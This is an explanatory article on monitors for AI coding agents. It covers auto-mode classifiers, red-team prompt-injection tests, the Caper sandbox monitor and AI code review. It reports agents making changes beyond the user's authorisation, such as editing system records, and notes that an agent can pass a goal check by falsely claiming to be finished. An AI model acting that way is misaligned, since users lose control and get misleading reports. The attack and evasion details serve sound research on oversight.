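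Ten complaints don't give a false alarm rate, and even an accurate overall rate could hide frequent false alarms in one group of users. If security specialists accounted for 1 percent of sessions and the classifier wrongly flagged 20 percent of theirs but none of anyone else's, the overall rate would be only 0.2 percent.

OpenAI applies a less sensitive classifier to security professionals who verify their identity. This follows the rule for setting thresholds in the theory section if misuse is less common among verified users. The article reports that some applicants waited weeks and that false flags interfered with at least one user's verification.

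### Tests outside the company's own traffic

Claude Code's classifier did much worse in a test that outside researchers designed to be difficult. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for managing software systems in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. The agent made 253 changes in response, and auto mode let through 81.0 percent of those that went beyond the user's authorisation (95 percent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4 percent).

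Part of the problem was that the classifier never examined about 37 percent of the changes, because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows automatically. When the usual command for cleaning up old files was unavailable, the agent often edited the system's records instead. On these tasks, auto mode missed 92.9 percent of the unauthorised changes.

The classifier also did no better than random blocking on the 160 actions it did examine, blocking 29.7 percent of the unauthorised ones and 31.9 percent of the authorised ones. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to their unusually ambiguous tasks. Since their test in April, Anthropic has also given the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

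Anthropic commissioned Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier and then test the improved version on new attacks. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the original missed, but missed about 2 percent of those that the original caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic never had access to the new attacks, so the gain cannot have come only from fixes for known examples.

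In a second commissioned test, Trajectory Labs measured what the monitors added to the models' own resistance to planted instructions. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, all containing instructions meant to make the agent steal data or commit fraud.

| Agent | Successful attacks without reviewer | Successful attacks with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, average of recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
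| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code had the better result, but its monitor contributed almost nothing to it because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own. The difference was much larger for Codex, which had about 70 percent fewer successful attacks with Auto-review, but the comparison mode lacked the sandbox as well as Auto-review. Both companies have since updated their software. Willison would like more independent confirmation of the Claude Code results and raises the possibility of attacks hidden in third-party software packages.

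### What happens to the rest of the work

A monitor that prevents harm can also prevent the agent from finishing its task. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Shall We Approve?*, using 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which a reasonable-looking request can lead to harm such as leaked passwords or deleted data. A safe completion is a task finished without harm, and a safe refusal is a task the agent declined or paused before causing harm. All three systems in the table ran in Claude Code with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent.

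| Monitor | Harmful outcome | Safe completion | Safe refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of file changes, no approval | 21.2% | 54.1% | 14.1% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 18.3% |
| Caper, the researchers' own monitor | 10.0% | 45.5% | 20.7% |

Compared with the change summaries, auto mode reduced harmful outcomes by 6.4 percentage points and safe completions by 10.1 points. The operator would lose about 1.6 safe completions for each harmful outcome avoided. That tradeoff is worthwhile if it prevents harm as serious as a leaked customer database, but not if it only prevents the loss of a file that the user can restore.

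The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of auto mode, because the summaries can prompt the agent to undo its own changes, which gives the first system some protection too. An agent with neither summaries nor approval had a harmful outcome in 19.7 percent of tasks and completed 57.4 percent safely, but it ran outside Claude Code. Wu and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's classifier instead of Anthropic's model, and ran each task only once.

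Caper checks what a command does by running it in a sandbox, without having to predict its effects. It saves the sandbox's state, runs the command and gives a language model a short report of the effects, such as changed files and attempted network connections. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

The same command can do different things in different projects. In one test, a user asked the agent to run a database migration, and the command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so Caper blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

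Wu and colleagues also built 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool secretly damaged a file, and paired each with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. Auto mode blocked the critical command in 3.9 percent of both the dangerous tasks and the twins, so it did not distinguish between them. In the researchers' own agent setup, Caper blocked 84.3 percent of the harmful commands and 1.0 percent of the harmless ones. When a language model predicted the effects from the code instead of observing them, harm was just as rare, but the monitor wrongly blocked 61.8 percent of the twins.

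These tasks favour a monitor that observes effects, because the researchers hid the danger from anyone reading only the command. The method also needs a sandbox that blocks outside connections, since restoring files can't undo a message that has already been sent. An attacker could write a tool that is harmless during the trial run and does damage later.

Even Caper reduced safe completions, from 57.4 to 48.6 percent in the researchers' setup, while cutting harmful outcomes from 19.7 to 6.7 percent. Most of the lost completions became safe refusals. Users could sometimes finish such a task by answering a question, so the benchmark may overstate how much work is lost when a person is available.

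Running Caper's model on SABER cost 1.35 cents per task, compared with about half a cent for the agent, and a typical decision took 3.2 seconds. The researchers estimated that auto mode's classifier cost at most 5.5 cents per task, before any savings from reused computation. Both monitors used a more expensive model than the agent did, so they would add proportionally less to the cost of a top-priced agent. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for auto mode's checks in August 2026.

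### Monitors of finished work

A monitor can also examine an agent's finished work before anyone uses it. OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, reads a pull request and posts comments warning the developer of likely bugs.

A reviewer that comments on everything would find more bugs, but developers might stop reading its comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, therefore accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in return for higher precision. They recommend making a comment only when its expected value is positive:

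P × saving − cost of checking − (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

P is the chance that the comment is correct. Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes, finding a real bug early saves an hour, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. The comment is then worth making if P is above 21 percent. For a minor style issue that saves only 6 minutes, P must be above 94 percent.

The formula leaves out how each false alarm affects developers' willingness to read the next comment. A reviewer that detects 80 percent of bugs, but whose comments only 40 percent of developers keep reading, would help developers catch 32 percent of bugs. One that detects half of the bugs and keeps 90 percent of developers reading would help them catch 45 percent.

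GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when the researchers gave it the whole repository and let it run code. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines can't check how they affect other parts of the program. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, developers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. This is a rough measure of precision, because a developer may follow a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. More than 80 percent of reactions to comments were positive, but people who react may differ from those who don't.

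The measure closest to task performance is how often bugs reach users. Trębacz and colleagues report fewer cases in which developers had to repair code after merging it, but give no figures or comparison group. Improvements in other tools and practices over the same period could also explain the drop.

The reviewer commented on 36 percent of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on code that people had written. One possible reason is that the reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model and may miss the same problems. When the researchers limited the reviewer's computation, its detection of known bugs also fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. But the test used only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it excludes problems that both the model and the human reviewers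 missed.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the agent has met a goal set by the user. The monitor is a small model that judges this from the conversation. If the agent has not met the goal, it continues working, with the model's reason as guidance. If the model judges the goal impossible, the attempt ends.

This evaluator can't run commands or open files. It works for a goal such as passing every test in a folder, because the agent runs the tests and the results appear in the conversation. For a goal such as "finish the project", the agent can pass by claiming to be done. A false alarm makes the agent keep working on a finished task, while after a miss the user receives unfinished work and may now be less inclined to check it.
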